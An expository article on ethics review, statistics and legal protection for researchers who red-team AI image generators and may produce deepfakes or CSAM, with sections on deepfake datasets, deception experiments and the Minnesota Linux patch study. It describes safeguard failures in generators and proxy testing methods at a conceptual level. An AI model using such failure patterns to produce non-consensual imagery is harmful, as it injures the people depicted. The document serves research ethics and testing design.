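# Ethics review and legal immunity for researchers who produce harmful AI outputs in safety testing

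## What harmful-output testing is, and which rules apply to it

Harmful-output testing checks whether an AI system can be made to produce material that would harm someone or break the law if misused. Developers do it before they release a model, and academics, journalists and regulators do it afterwards. A successful test poses a problem for ethics committees and the law, because the tester then possesses the kind of material that testing is meant to prevent.

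Suppose a team tests whether an image generator will undress a real person in a photograph. If it does, the result is a deepfake, meaning an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording that realistically shows a person doing or saying something they did not. It is also non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). That term also covers real photographs shared without permission, but AI testers mostly use it for sexual deepfakes of adults. If the person in the photograph is a child, the output is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes AI-made images where the law covers them, and much stricter rules apply.

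The team could start by reading the company's usage policy, but they would learn only what the company forbids its customers to do, not what the software does when a customer asks. Announcements of new safeguards are not much more informative. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), by the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, cites a check by the media-rating company NewsGuard on two chatbots whose makers had reportedly strengthened them against false news stories. Five months later, the chatbots produced such stories at the same rate.

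So the team has to try it. They would probably call the work red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as a misuser or attacker would. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six industry exercises and a large body of research and found no agreement on what red teaming covers, who should do it or what counts as success. A promise of legal protection for "red teaming" that doesn't define the term therefore leaves testers unsure whether their work is covered. Some testers don't act as attackers at all, and instead send innocent requests to see whether the system produces something harmful anyway.

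### Refusal tests, proxy tests and tests that produce the material

The simplest option is a refusal test, which involves sending the request many times and counting how often the generator declines. People easily misread the count, because a generator may fail to refuse and still return something useless, or return nothing because it did not recognise the request, in which case a rewording might get through. ActiveFence, a safety company whose scoring Ofcom describes, records unrecognised requests separately from true refusals, reasoning that a model that fails to recognise a dangerous request today may recognise it once it becomes more capable. Refusals also vary from one try to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared 20 runs per prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, a small text model, and found that a single try misclassifies about 7.5% of prompts.

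Testing whether a system refuses to make a harmful image can also produce one. If the safeguard fails, the team has produced the material whether it planned to or not. A developer with access to the system's internals can stop the process before an image exists, but an outsider with an ordinary account usually cannot. For CSAM, the request alone may be a crime. Ofcom points out that UK law covers attempts, and *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) describes US law as forbidding the attempt regardless of intent or success.

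A proxy test lets researchers infer, without generating prohibited material, whether a model could make it. One method is to test a harmless concept instead. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained image models on pictures of blonde people and, separately, on pictures of people in glasses. The models could then draw blondes in glasses, a combination absent from their training data. By analogy, a model trained on both ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography might be able to combine those too. Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, used a child wearing glasses as their stand-in. Models could still produce that picture after 94% of the child images were removed from the training data.

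Another way is to examine the model's internal activity. Suriyakumar and colleagues studied the small add-on files that hobbyists trade online to specialise an image generator. They fed random noise through a generator fitted with an add-on, recorded the internal activity at each step, and trained a classifier to judge from that record whether the add-on had been trained on sexual images. Without rendering any images, the method distinguished benign add-ons from harmful ones, including some specialised for CSAM that the researchers accessed through authorised bodies.

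Proxies are good evidence, but for a narrower claim than a direct test would support. The glasses experiments show that models can combine concepts, but they don't test the filter that should catch nudity. The internal record shows what someone trained an add-on to do, but not whether a finished product, with its filters, will produce a nude image from a stranger's photograph. The team could use a computer-generated face to spare any real person, but the result will mislead if the safeguard works partly by recognising real people. It seems right to use proxies first wherever they can answer the question. Where they can't, the team is left with a test that produces the material, and the amount it produces then matters.

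### How much material a test has to produce

If the question is whether the generator can do this at all, one confirmed output settles it. A second picture adds very little.

Showing that failures are rare is harder. Let p be the chance that one attempt yields the forbidden picture, and suppose the team makes n independent attempts and gets none. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

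(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and the bound is p ≈ 3/n. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 clean attempts.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical reviewers use it when no one in a drug trial has a suspected side effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI and gives the exact counts.

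| Failure rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Smaller tests can give false reassurance. By Kaur's figures, a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 59% chance of completing a 520-prompt test without failing.

These counts are also minimums, because they assume independent attempts. If the team writes 120 requests and rewords each one 25 times, even a mild correlation among the rewordings (0.1 in Kaur's example) means the 3,000 attempts carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. An expert who sends a hundred requests, adjusting each based on the last reply, has run one trial. The bound also holds only for the kinds of request and photograph in the test, so 3,000 attempts on studio portraits without a harmful output are weak evidence about holiday photos.

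The 3,000 attempts are requests for deepfakes, and a run without failures produces none. The first failure already defeats the claim that the run was meant to support, so the team can stop there, report the flaw and wait for a repair. It then restarts the count from zero, because the earlier attempts tested a system that no longer exists. Each version of the generator therefore produces at most one harmful picture, provided a person or a program checks each output before the next request goes out. Without such checks, a script that sends 3,000 requests overnight to a generator with a 10% failure rate will leave about 300 deepfakes on the team's server by morning.

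Measuring a failure rate produces more harmful outputs than showing that the rate is low. Estimating a rate of around 10% to within two percentage points takes roughly 865 attempts, and therefore produces about 86 harmful pictures. That estimate can be useful, for example to compare two safeguards. But if the developer will fix the flaw after seeing a single example, the other 85 pictures are unnecessary. A committee reviewing the plan can ask what decision would change because of the next output, and refuse any output for which nobody has an answer. In a worked example from Ofcom, a fictional company sends 10,000 prompts about eating disorders to its chatbot and calculates the share that succeed. That design is defensible for text that depicts nobody, but it would be very hard to defend for sexual images of a real woman.

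### Who can be harmed

The depicted person is a real person whose likeness appears in a test output, whether or not they take part in the study. Most depicted people will never hear of the study. Researchers can address this by using only photographs of adults who have agreed to this particular use. That should be enough for many tests, though a few willing colleagues are a narrow sample of the people a misuser would target.

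The public availability of a person's photographs doesn't establish that the person has agreed to their use in research. Cretu and colleagues took photographs of a celebrity child from the child's public social media profiles, believing at the time that publication signalled consent and that such use was normal in their field. They later wondered whether they should have bought posed stock photographs instead, and concluded that ideally they would have asked the child and a parent. This consent problem arose even though the study used glasses as a stand-in for abusive content to avoid producing any.

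Seeing the output can also harm other people, including colleagues who label it and readers of a careless publication. Software can review some of the output instead, but it makes mistakes. One developer told Ofcom that its classifier had mistaken belly buttons for sexual content. The social media company Snap and its testing contractor HackerOne blurred harmful images until a tester chose to reveal them.

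Testing can affect the public if the picture, the method or a modified model leaks. A leaked model can go on producing pictures. Cretu and colleagues recognised that a model able to reproduce a real child's likeness could harm that child if the model became public.

Testers are also at risk of distress, losing their accounts and, in some places, prosecution. Their interests can conflict with those of the person depicted. Deleting an image immediately is best for that person, but the file may be the tester's best evidence of having made only one.

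### Ethics review, law and terms of service

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews research before it starts. Its main job is to protect human subjects, the people a study interacts with or whose identifiable private information it handles. A person depicted in an AI output does not clearly fit that definition if their photograph was already public. A committee can stop a university study or require changes to it, but many companies and journalists have no such committee.

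Criminal and civil law apply to everybody. In England and Wales, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made it an offence, from 6 February 2026, to intentionally create a sexual deepfake of an adult without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The offence does not require sharing the image. It is also an offence to ask someone else to create such an image, even if they never do, so on the wording of the Act a team leader may commit an offence by sending a colleague a stranger's photograph with instructions to make one. The person depicted may also sue under civil law.

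An AI company's terms of service are its contract with users, and they usually forbid eliciting harmful outputs. The company enforces them itself, typically by closing the user's account, and can do so without proving anything in court. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that none of the seven leading developers it examined offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers.

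Clearance under one of these sets of rules doesn't carry over to the others, because a different party controls each one. An ethics committee acts for its institution and cannot bind a prosecutor. A company can waive its right to enforce its contract, but it cannot excuse a crime or waive the depicted person's claim. A prosecutor who declines to charge a tester cannot make the company reopen the tester's account. The same is true of state and federal law. Tech Policy Press, in *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but that the exemption doesn't protect testers from stricter federal law. Ethics committee approval could still support a tester's claim to have had a good reason, but a court would treat it as evidence and could find it insufficient.

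### Forms of legal protection

People often use "safe harbour" for any of these protections, which differ greatly in strength. Strictly, a safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects conduct from a penalty if stated conditions are met. One common condition is good faith, which means acting to find or fix a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. Depending on the arrangement, the company, a prosecutor or a court may judge whether someone acted in good faith.

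- A contractual waiver is a company's promise not to enforce its terms against a tester who keeps to certain conditions. Researchers asked AI companies for one in 2024. It binds only the company that gives it.
- A non-prosecution policy is a prosecutor's published statement that certain conduct should not be charged. The conduct remains illegal, the prosecutor can withdraw the policy, and private parties can still sue.
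- A statutory defence is a ground written into law on which a person who did a prohibited act is not guilty. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has one for anybody with a "reasonable excuse", a phrase it does not define. The accused has to prove it, which means the protection may arrive only after an investigation and a trial.
- A licence is permission that an authority grants in advance to a particular person or organisation. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes a scheme of this kind for AI testers, in which a minister authorises them, attaches conditions, may charge fees, and can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Legally it still works through a defence, but the tester knows beforehand who qualifies.
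- Full immunity would mean that the tester faces no liability for the conduct at all, with no conditions to meet and no excuse to prove.

Full immunity is rare, and provisions that seem to grant it tend to have conditions. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or supply tools for creating sexual deepfakes. An internet provider that merely carries such a tool across its network "does not commit an offence", but only if it did not start the transmission, choose the recipient or alter the contents. People investigating crime and Ofcom's own staff have less protection, because they have only a defence, which they must prove.

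## Deepfake datasets and experiments under the US human-subjects rules

University researchers usually have to satisfy an ethics committee before legal protection becomes a question. In the United States, these committees apply the Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects, called the Common Rule because many federal agencies share it. The rule was a response to experiments on people who did not know what researchers were doing to them. *Human Subjects Protection in the Era of Deepfakes* (Nishimura, 2023) gives the example of the Tuskegee study, whose staff let Black men with syphilis believe they were being treated when they were not. A rule designed for such cases fits less well when a researcher copies a stranger's face from the internet and never contacts the stranger.

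### What the Common Rule covers

The current rule (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*) applies only to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, including federally supported research abroad. It normally doesn't cover a study that a company pays for itself.

The rules define research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A study of how often image generators undress people in photographs would qualify. A developer's routine check of one product might not, if the only aim is to learn whether that product is ready. The definition also excludes journalism that focuses on the particular people it collects information about. That exclusion is an awkward fit for a reporter who tries a generator on a senator's photograph, because the reporter is investigating the generator rather than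 the senator. However, the rules do not apply to a newsroom without federal research money anyway.

A human subject is a living person who meets at least one of two conditions:

- The investigator obtains information about the person through interaction or intervention, and uses it. Interaction includes any communication. Intervention includes physical procedures and changes to the person's surroundings.
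- The investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information about the person.

"Private" has a narrower meaning in these rules than in ordinary speech. It covers behaviour in a setting where a person can reasonably expect that nobody is watching or recording. It also covers information that a person gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical record. A face in a YouTube video may identify someone, but a person who posted the video publicly can't claim either expectation. A person has a stronger claim if a stranger secretly filmed them and posted the video.

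Some research on human subjects is exempt from most of the rule. One exemption covers surveys and the observation of public behaviour, for example where the records are anonymous or disclosing them would not harm the subjects. Another covers brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree beforehand. A third, which matters a good deal for deepfakes, covers the reuse of identifiable private information that is already publicly available.

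If no exemption applies, the committee must find that the plan minimises risks to subjects and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It also checks that the selection of subjects is fair, that the researchers will protect privacy, and that they will obtain informed consent or qualify for a waiver.

Under the Common Rule, a committee weighing a study's risks should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Suppose a team films an actor, swaps the actor's face and publishes the method. The committee can count the harm to the actor if the footage leaks, but it should not count the harm to other people if harassers later use the method on them. The importance of the knowledge still counts in the study's favour, so the comparison leans towards approval. The rule's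 example of a long-range effect is a change in public policy, and the clause plausibly protects researchers from committees that dislike where their findings might lead. But when a study produces a tool that anyone can misuse, the committee doesn't weigh the main danger. Some biology research goes through a separate review for misuse, but the Common Rule doesn't provide one for deepfakes.

The rule requires institutions to have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks "to subjects or others". A committee may therefore learn of an injury to a bystander even though it had no duty to weigh that risk when it approved the study.

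### Datasets made with paid actors

Researchers need large collections of known deepfakes to train and compare detection programs. Facebook built one for a public competition, the Deepfake Detection Challenge. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (2019) introduced a first release of about 5,000 videos, for which paid actors had agreed to the use and manipulation of their likenesses. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) described the full version. Facebook filmed 3,426 paid actors in 48,190 videos, more than 38 days of footage, and produced 104,500 fake clips. (A table in the paper lists 960 people, possibly because the released clips use only some of the actors filmed.) Every actor consented to the filming, to the use of the footage for machine learning and to the alteration of their face.

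The film crews communicated with the actors and recorded information about them, so the actors would be human subjects in any federally supported version of this project. Unless a federal agency was supporting Facebook's work, the Common Rule did not require the company to ask for their consent. Facebook asked for it after public criticism of earlier datasets that used people's faces without consent.

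Under the rule, a consent form has to explain the purpose, the procedures and the foreseeable risks, and make clear that subjects can stop at any time without penalty. It can't make them give up legal rights or release the researchers from liability for negligence. A standard commercial release in which an actor waives all claims would therefore not be allowed.

Consent also covers only what the person agreed to. *BabelFake* (2026), a more recent dataset of people speaking several languages, used a consent form that explained deepfakes, their risks and the right to have data deleted. It promised that the fakes would be benign, with no misleading, harmful or inappropriate content. A team testing whether a generator will undress people could not reuse that footage, even though the speakers had agreed to be deepfaked. The right to deletion also has practical limits, because it is hard to recall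 copies that other laboratories have already downloaded.

A dataset made with volunteers can still include people who never consented. Facebook's test material contained some deepfakes that were already in circulation. A face swap also depicts two people, the one who supplies the face and the one in the original video. Dolhansky and colleagues point out that 100 people consented for another dataset, DeeperForensics-1.0, but its creators pasted faces into videos from the internet.

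### Datasets made from YouTube videos

Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019), in *FaceForensics++*, downloaded 1,000 YouTube videos. They searched for tags such as "newscaster", "interview" and "video blog", and kept clips of adequate resolution in which the face was unobstructed and nearly front-facing. An early version applied three methods to these clips and yielded 3,000 fake videos, or more than 1.5 million images. The team also published the models trained on each pair of people, noting that they make it easy to generate more manipulations of the same people. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Celeb-DF*, made 5,639 deepfakes from 590 YouTube interview clips of 59 celebrities. They chose celebrities because viewers notice flaws more readily in familiar faces and because celebrities seemed to be the main targets of real deepfakes. Dolhansky and colleagues count no agreeing subjects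 in either dataset.

Building a deepfake dataset counts as research under the Common Rule. Researchers in Germany and Italy made FaceForensics++, but it may have had US federal support, because the paper's acknowledgements mention the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The people in the videos are mostly alive and often identifiable. But the researchers did not interact with them, and the footage they collected was not private, so the people shown are not human subjects and the ethics committee has no one to protect. If a committee decided that some of the footage was private, the exemption for publicly available information would probably still remove the study from review.

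Rössler and colleagues also showed each of 143 people, mostly computer science students, 60 images for a few seconds apiece and asked which were fake. Participants were right about 71% of the time on high-quality video and 61% on low-quality video. Under the Common Rule's definition, the participants were human subjects because the researchers interacted with them and used their answers, but the people whose faces had been swapped were not.

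Later projects make the same distinction between using public pictures and running experiments on recruited people. *So-Fake* (2025) used pictures from public social media posts without asking the people in them, on the grounds that it used only public content and involved no direct interaction with account holders. It had no institutional ethics review, but people can ask to have a picture and any fakes made from it removed. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a study of how well people spot fake faces, had approval from a University of Cambridge committee for its experiments on viewers recruited online.

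Researchers also keep making new fakes from old footage. *Celeb-DF++* (2025) extends the celebrity collection to 22 deepfake methods. For *RLDF*, Reddy and Das (2026) used the FaceForensics++ videos to make fakes that change only part of the face. They took 32 frames from each of 1,000 pairs of videos and applied eight face-swapping methods to eight regions of the face, for a total of 2,048,000 fake images. A person who posted a video blog before 2019 may now appear in thousands of these images.

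### A single photograph in a commercial generator

Testing for harmful outputs usually needs much less material. In the earlier example, the team uploads one photograph to a commercial image generator and asks it to remove the person's clothes. Whether the Common Rule protects that person depends mainly on where the photograph came from.

If a colleague volunteers the picture, the team has interacted with the colleague, who is a human subject and has to give informed consent. If the picture comes from a patient file or a private account, it is probably identifiable private information, and the person is again a subject. But if the team copies the picture from a stranger's public profile, neither condition clearly applies. Whether the person is a subject depends on how the researcher obtained the information about them and whether it was private, not on whether the team generates an image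 of them in a party hat or nude.

One plausible way round this conclusion is to argue that the definition covers private information that an investigator "generates", and that a realistic nude image seems private. But the rule describes private behaviour as behaviour "that occurs", and the scene in a deepfake never took place. A committee could reply that the definition only gives examples of what private information "includes", and that a convincing picture of somebody's body exposes them in much the same way whether or not it is accurate. That reading seems reasonable, but a researcher who wants to avoid review can point to the more literal one.

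*NAMESAKES* (2026) prompts image generators with people's names to examine which public figures the generators have memorised. The people depicted did not explicitly consent. The project counted as exempt under its institutions' policies because it used de-identified data from the people who labelled images and did not analyse private information about living individuals. The paper acknowledges that someone could misuse the method to find people whom a model can already depict, but a review confined to the labellers doesn't cover this risk to the people depicted.

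### Whether to extend review to depicted people

Nishimura, writing in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that deepfake work should count as human-subjects research. Her immediate concern is the US Defense Department, which has funded deepfake detection and has also sought deepfake technology for influence operations. She argues that people can replace a stolen credit card but not a face or a voice. A deepfake that makes someone appear to say or do things takes away part of their control over their own life and can humiliate them. The government already has committees and consent rules for research that threatens people's dignity, so it could apply those instead of inventing a new system.

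She illustrates the proposal with DeepMedia, a contractor that sold deepfake detection to the Air Force and held data on more than a million faces, images and voices. The Air Force's research laboratory would have to see documents showing that the people in the data had understood and accepted the research. A separate statute already bars the Defense Department from spending money on human-subjects research without informed consent.

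Her argument is weak where she claims that datasets with personally identifiable information are "indisputably" human-subjects research. If researchers don't interact with the people in the data, the rule requires the information to be private as well as identifiable. Her claim holds for actors whom a company films, and it would probably hold for customers who upload family videos to a translation app if the company then reused the videos for research, but it doesn't hold for a newsreader on YouTube. Her article is more persuasive as an argument for changing what the rule covers than as a description of what it already requires.

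Agencies could make that change without rewriting the regulation. They must re-examine the meaning of "identifiable private information" at least every four years, and can change their interpretation through guidance. A new interpretation alone might achieve little, since the exemption for publicly available information would remain. But an agency head can also apply some or all of the rule to research that the agency supports and the rule does not otherwise cover.

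Nishimura acknowledges that the main drawback is losing access to data that adversaries use freely, which could weaken detection. This is less worrying because Dolhansky and colleagues found that a detector trained only on the paid actors in Facebook's dataset could generalise to real deepfakes in circulation. Detection research can therefore rely at least partly on people who agree to take part, but they are a poor substitute when researchers test whether a generator protects famous people in particular.

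A broader objection is that much ordinary scholarship uses public information about identifiable people. If every public photograph or speech triggered review, committees would spend much of their time on studies that endanger nobody. They would waive consent for many of these studies, as the rule allows when the research poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver and would not adversely affect people's rights and welfare. Swapping two newsreaders' faces in a secure laboratory might meet those conditions, but making a sexual image of a stranger would not.

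That difference suggests a narrower trigger for review. A funding agency could require it when a project will create sexual, criminal or otherwise damaging depictions of identifiable people who have not agreed to them, but not for other uses of public pictures. This would cover the harmful-output tests that most need scrutiny and add only a modest burden. It would still not apply to companies or hobbyists working without federal support.

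### Experiments that show deepfakes to participants

When researchers show people deepfakes and record their reactions, the viewers are clearly human subjects. It is harder to decide how much the researchers may hide from them, because a viewer who knows which video is fake may not react naturally.

The Common Rule permits deception under conditions. The exemption for brief, harmless experiments allows researchers to deceive subjects about the study's nature or purposes only if the subjects agree in advance that they will be unaware of the truth or misled about it. A researcher who doesn't want to give that warning needs the committee to approve an altered consent process, under the same conditions as a waiver. One condition is that subjects receive additional pertinent information afterwards, whenever appropriate, which researchers call debriefing. Covert field experiments can't use the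 exemption because their subjects never agree to take part.

Debriefing assumes that people can set aside a false impression once they learn the truth. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested a closely related assumption in three experiments approved by an ethics committee at the University of Bristol. They made their own videos with actors. In one, a fictional local official seems to admit taking a bribe. In another, a fictional vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. Some viewers were first warned that the video was a deepfake. All viewers then rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), where 0 meant it was impossible to say.

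The first experiment had 175 participants. Those who saw the bribery deepfake after a specific warning gave an average guilt rating of 0.87. The average was −0.40 in a comparison group that saw a version with the incriminating words obscured. Some warned viewers may have disbelieved the warning, so the researchers looked separately at the 52 who said they thought the video was fake. Of these, 54% still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty, compared with 12% of the comparison group.

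The second experiment (275 participants) and the third (223) added real videos with the same scripts. The second also included a general warning that deepfakes exist. The table shows the share of viewers who judged the person guilty and gave the video's content as a reason.

| Warning before the video | Official, deepfake | Official, real video | Influencer, deepfake | Influencer, real video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
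| None | 86.5% | 89.7% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| "Deepfakes exist" | 62.5% | 82.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 47.1% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 78.9% |

The specific warning helped, but about half of the viewers who received it still treated the fake confession as evidence. Each group had only 34 to 60 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A more serious problem is that the official and the influencer were fictional, so some participants may have been answering a question about the story, in which the character might well be guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out.

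Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, which reports two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a local politician. A warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but warned viewers still rated him guiltier than people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. Even together, the warning and this information removed only about half of the video's effect. The larger samples make chance an unlikely explanation, though this case was fictional too.

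These studies tested warnings given before a video, whereas a debriefing comes afterwards. Both teams debriefed their participants, and Clark and Lewandowsky gave a separate explanation to those who had been told that a real video was fake. Neither team reported measuring beliefs again after the debriefing, so it is unclear how well it works. Still, a committee would be unwise to assume that a paragraph of debriefing at the end of a survey restores everyone's earlier opinion.

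A lingering belief about a fictional official does little damage, but if the video shows a real politician, participants may leave the study thinking worse of someone who never took part. The committee's approval criteria concern risks to subjects, so they don't cover this harm to the politician. Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing the character and hiring an actor, as both teams did. The actor's consent should cover what the character will appear to confess, since viewers may recognise the actor's face later.

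### What university guidance on AI covers

Universities have begun to tell researchers how ethics committees will treat AI, mostly when it is used as a research tool. The University of California, Irvine's *Artificial Intelligence + Human Research* (2024) lists three warning signs: the use or sharing of identifiable information, AI decisions that affect research subjects, and AI translation of consent forms. Researchers have to treat an AI tool as an outside vendor, because it may save and reuse whatever they enter. Purchasing staff review a vendor's terms of use for risks to the university. These terms usually forbid harmful-output tests, so the review could stop a test before the ethics committee discusses it.

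The University of Wisconsin–La Crosse's *IRB Tipsheet*, last updated in August 2025, covers the risk that AI will re-identify anonymous participants. The university also notes that the line between public and private spaces online is blurred, and asks researchers who collect online data with AI to document how they will protect privacy. Consent forms should explain what data the AI tool will receive and whether it can be removed later. The tipsheet also covers projects that train or test an AI tool on potentially identifiable private information from human subjects, which would include a volunteer's photograph.

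Neither document covers people depicted in AI outputs or what a researcher should do after producing a harmful output. A researcher planning the undressing test would find advice to check the vendor's privacy terms, but nothing on whether a stranger's public photograph is acceptable, who may look at the result or when to delete it. Two universities can't represent all of them, but their guidance follows the Common Rule's focus on participants and their data. The rule also lets university officials reject a study that the ethics committee has approved, so a university could require the depicted person's specific agreement even where federal law doesn't.

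## Two experiments on people who had not agreed: Linux patches and Reddit comments

Two university teams experimented on strangers without telling them. A University of Minnesota team sent flawed code to the people who maintain the Linux operating system, and a University of Zurich team posted AI-written arguments on the discussion site Reddit. Each team wanted to expose a real weakness and thought that asking permission would spoil the test. Only the Zurich study used AI, but the Minnesota study came first, and security researchers still cite it when they discuss ethics review.

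### Flawed patches for Linux

Linux runs on billions of phones, servers and other devices. Anyone can propose a change to its core, the kernel, by emailing a code change called a patch to the maintainers, who are mainly volunteers. Wu and Lu, in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, asked whether a malicious contributor could get a security flaw past the maintainers. They proposed the "hypocrite commit", a small patch that appears to fix a minor fault but also adds the missing condition for a serious flaw.

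Much of Wu and Lu's paper is an analysis of past patches and involves no experiment on people. They collected 138 recorded vulnerabilities that earlier contributors had accidentally introduced through small patches. They also took one common type of flaw and compared the cases that maintainers had blocked between January 2015 and August 2020 with those they had let in. Maintainers had caught about 57% of the flaws in a baseline group, but only 19% of those that depended on pieces of code running at the same time.

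In August 2020 the team also tested the maintainers directly. By Wu and Lu's account, they sent three flawed patches, each changing fewer than five lines, from a random Gmail account. As soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and supplied a correct version. They wrote that no flawed patch went beyond the email exchanges.

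The technical advisory board of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports the kernel's development, investigated in 2021 and gave a different account. Kroah-Hartman (2025) summarises the board's findings in *Trust and the Linux kernel*, and Cook (2021) quotes its list of the emails in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*. The emails came from two false identities, one of them "James Bond".

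| Sent in 2020 | Patch | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | An ordinary fix, sent from the wrong account | Maintainers ignored it because the author's name was invalid |
| 9 August | Contained a planted flaw | A maintainer rejected it at once |
| 20 August | Meant to contain a flaw, but valid | Maintainers accepted it, then later removed it because of the false name |
| 20 August | Contained a planted flaw | A maintainer saw that it was wrong and suggested solutions, but the sender ignored them |
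| 21 August | Contained a planted flaw | A maintainer saw that it was wrong and suggested solutions, and the sender apologised |

Kroah-Hartman is hardly neutral, since he is the senior maintainer who later banned the university. But the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) accepted the board's account, apart from one missing email address. Kroah-Hartman complains that Wu and Lu ignored the fact that maintainers had caught every flawed patch, but this may give the maintainers too much credit. The news site LWN, which destinyland quotes in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, reported that the planted bug was not always the reason maintainers rejected a patch. A maintainer could therefore have rejected a patch and still missed the flaw.

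Three patches are too few anyway to show how often reviewers accept planted flaws. By the formula for clean runs, three rejections in a row rule out only an acceptance rate above about 63%, so the review process might accept no planted flaws or more than half of them.

The valid patch is more troubling because it entered the kernel even though the researchers had meant it to be dangerous. According to Kroah-Hartman, they still described it as flawed in their paper. If they believed it was flawed when the maintainers accepted it, their safeguard failed, and Linux users escaped harm only because the researchers had misunderstood the code.

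### Why the ethics committee found no human subjects

The team did not consult the university's ethics committee before sending the patches. In *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) explained that they "honestly did not think this is human research". After they shared the paper's abstract on Twitter that November, other researchers objected, and some suggested talking to the committee. By 15 December the committee had issued a letter agreeing that the work was not human research. The paper mentions this letter but not that it came months after the experiment, so readers would naturally assume that the committee had checked the plan in advance.

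Wu and Lu argued that they had studied the patching process rather than individual behaviour, had emailed a community rather than particular people, and had collected no personal information. Sending someone a patch and reading the reply clearly counts as interaction under the Common Rule, so their argument depends on whether they obtained information "about" the maintainers. A committee could say that the replies were information about the Linux review process, much as a shop assistant who tells a researcher the opening hours gives information about the shop.

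The comparison doesn't quite work, because the study tested whether people would notice a mistake, and missing a flaw is a fact about the maintainer as well as the process. The researchers came close to accepting this in an open letter of April 2021, preserved in Kroah-Hartman's reply, *Re: An open letter to the Linux community* (Greg KH, 2021). They wrote that they were seeking consent from the people who had responded to the flawed patches, because releasing the patches would identify them. It is hard to see why they would need consent to publish the exchanges but not to provoke them.

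Wu and Lu also called the committee's letter an exemption, but that is a different finding from the one the committee made, since exempt research does involve human subjects. The exemption for brief, harmless experiments would not have applied anyway, because the maintainers had not agreed to be misled.

According to Kroah-Hartman's timeline, the university still maintained in late April 2021 that the study was not human-subjects research. Its computer science department, however, called the project "inappropriately designed" and "ill-conceived". The two positions are consistent, because a finding that a study has no human subjects ends the review before anyone has to consider whether the study is a good idea. The committee therefore did not have to ask what would happen to Linux users if a flawed patch got through, or whether it was fair to take up volunteers' time under a false name.

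### What the study cost the maintainers

In April 2021, another Minnesota developer sent poor-quality patches based on an experimental code-checking tool. Kroah-Hartman suspected more covert research and banned the university from contributing. The University of Minnesota's computer science department announced in its *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021) that it had suspended the work. The new patches turned out to be honest mistakes, but after the earlier deception the maintainers had no easy way of knowing that.

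They therefore re-examined all 435 of the university's past contributions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing, while most of the rest had already been fixed or no longer mattered. Kroah-Hartman credits 95 developers with helping. Wu and Lu had apologised in their FAQ for wasting maintainers' time, but they meant the time it takes to read three very short patches, not the time needed to check everything else their colleagues had sent.

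The Linux Foundation asked the university to identify every flawed patch, withdraw the paper, and ensure that future experiments on people were reviewed beforehand and normally done with their consent. The researchers withdrew the paper on 26 April. According to Kroah-Hartman, the conference would have revoked it a few hours later. The university also promised ethics training, but in February 2022, after another batch of incorrect patches, the university admitted that the training had never taken place.

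Corbet (2021), in *Looking back at the UMN episode*, reports that Kroah-Hartman saw some benefit in the study. He said security specialists had worried for years about deliberately harmful patches and were thankful that the affair had got people thinking about them. He also apologised for yelling at the researchers.

### The Menlo Report and ethics review at conferences

Computer scientists already had ethical guidance broader than the Common Rule. *The Menlo Report*, published by the US Department of Homeland Security in 2012, adapts three principles from the 1979 Belmont Report, a founding document of American research ethics, and adds a fourth.

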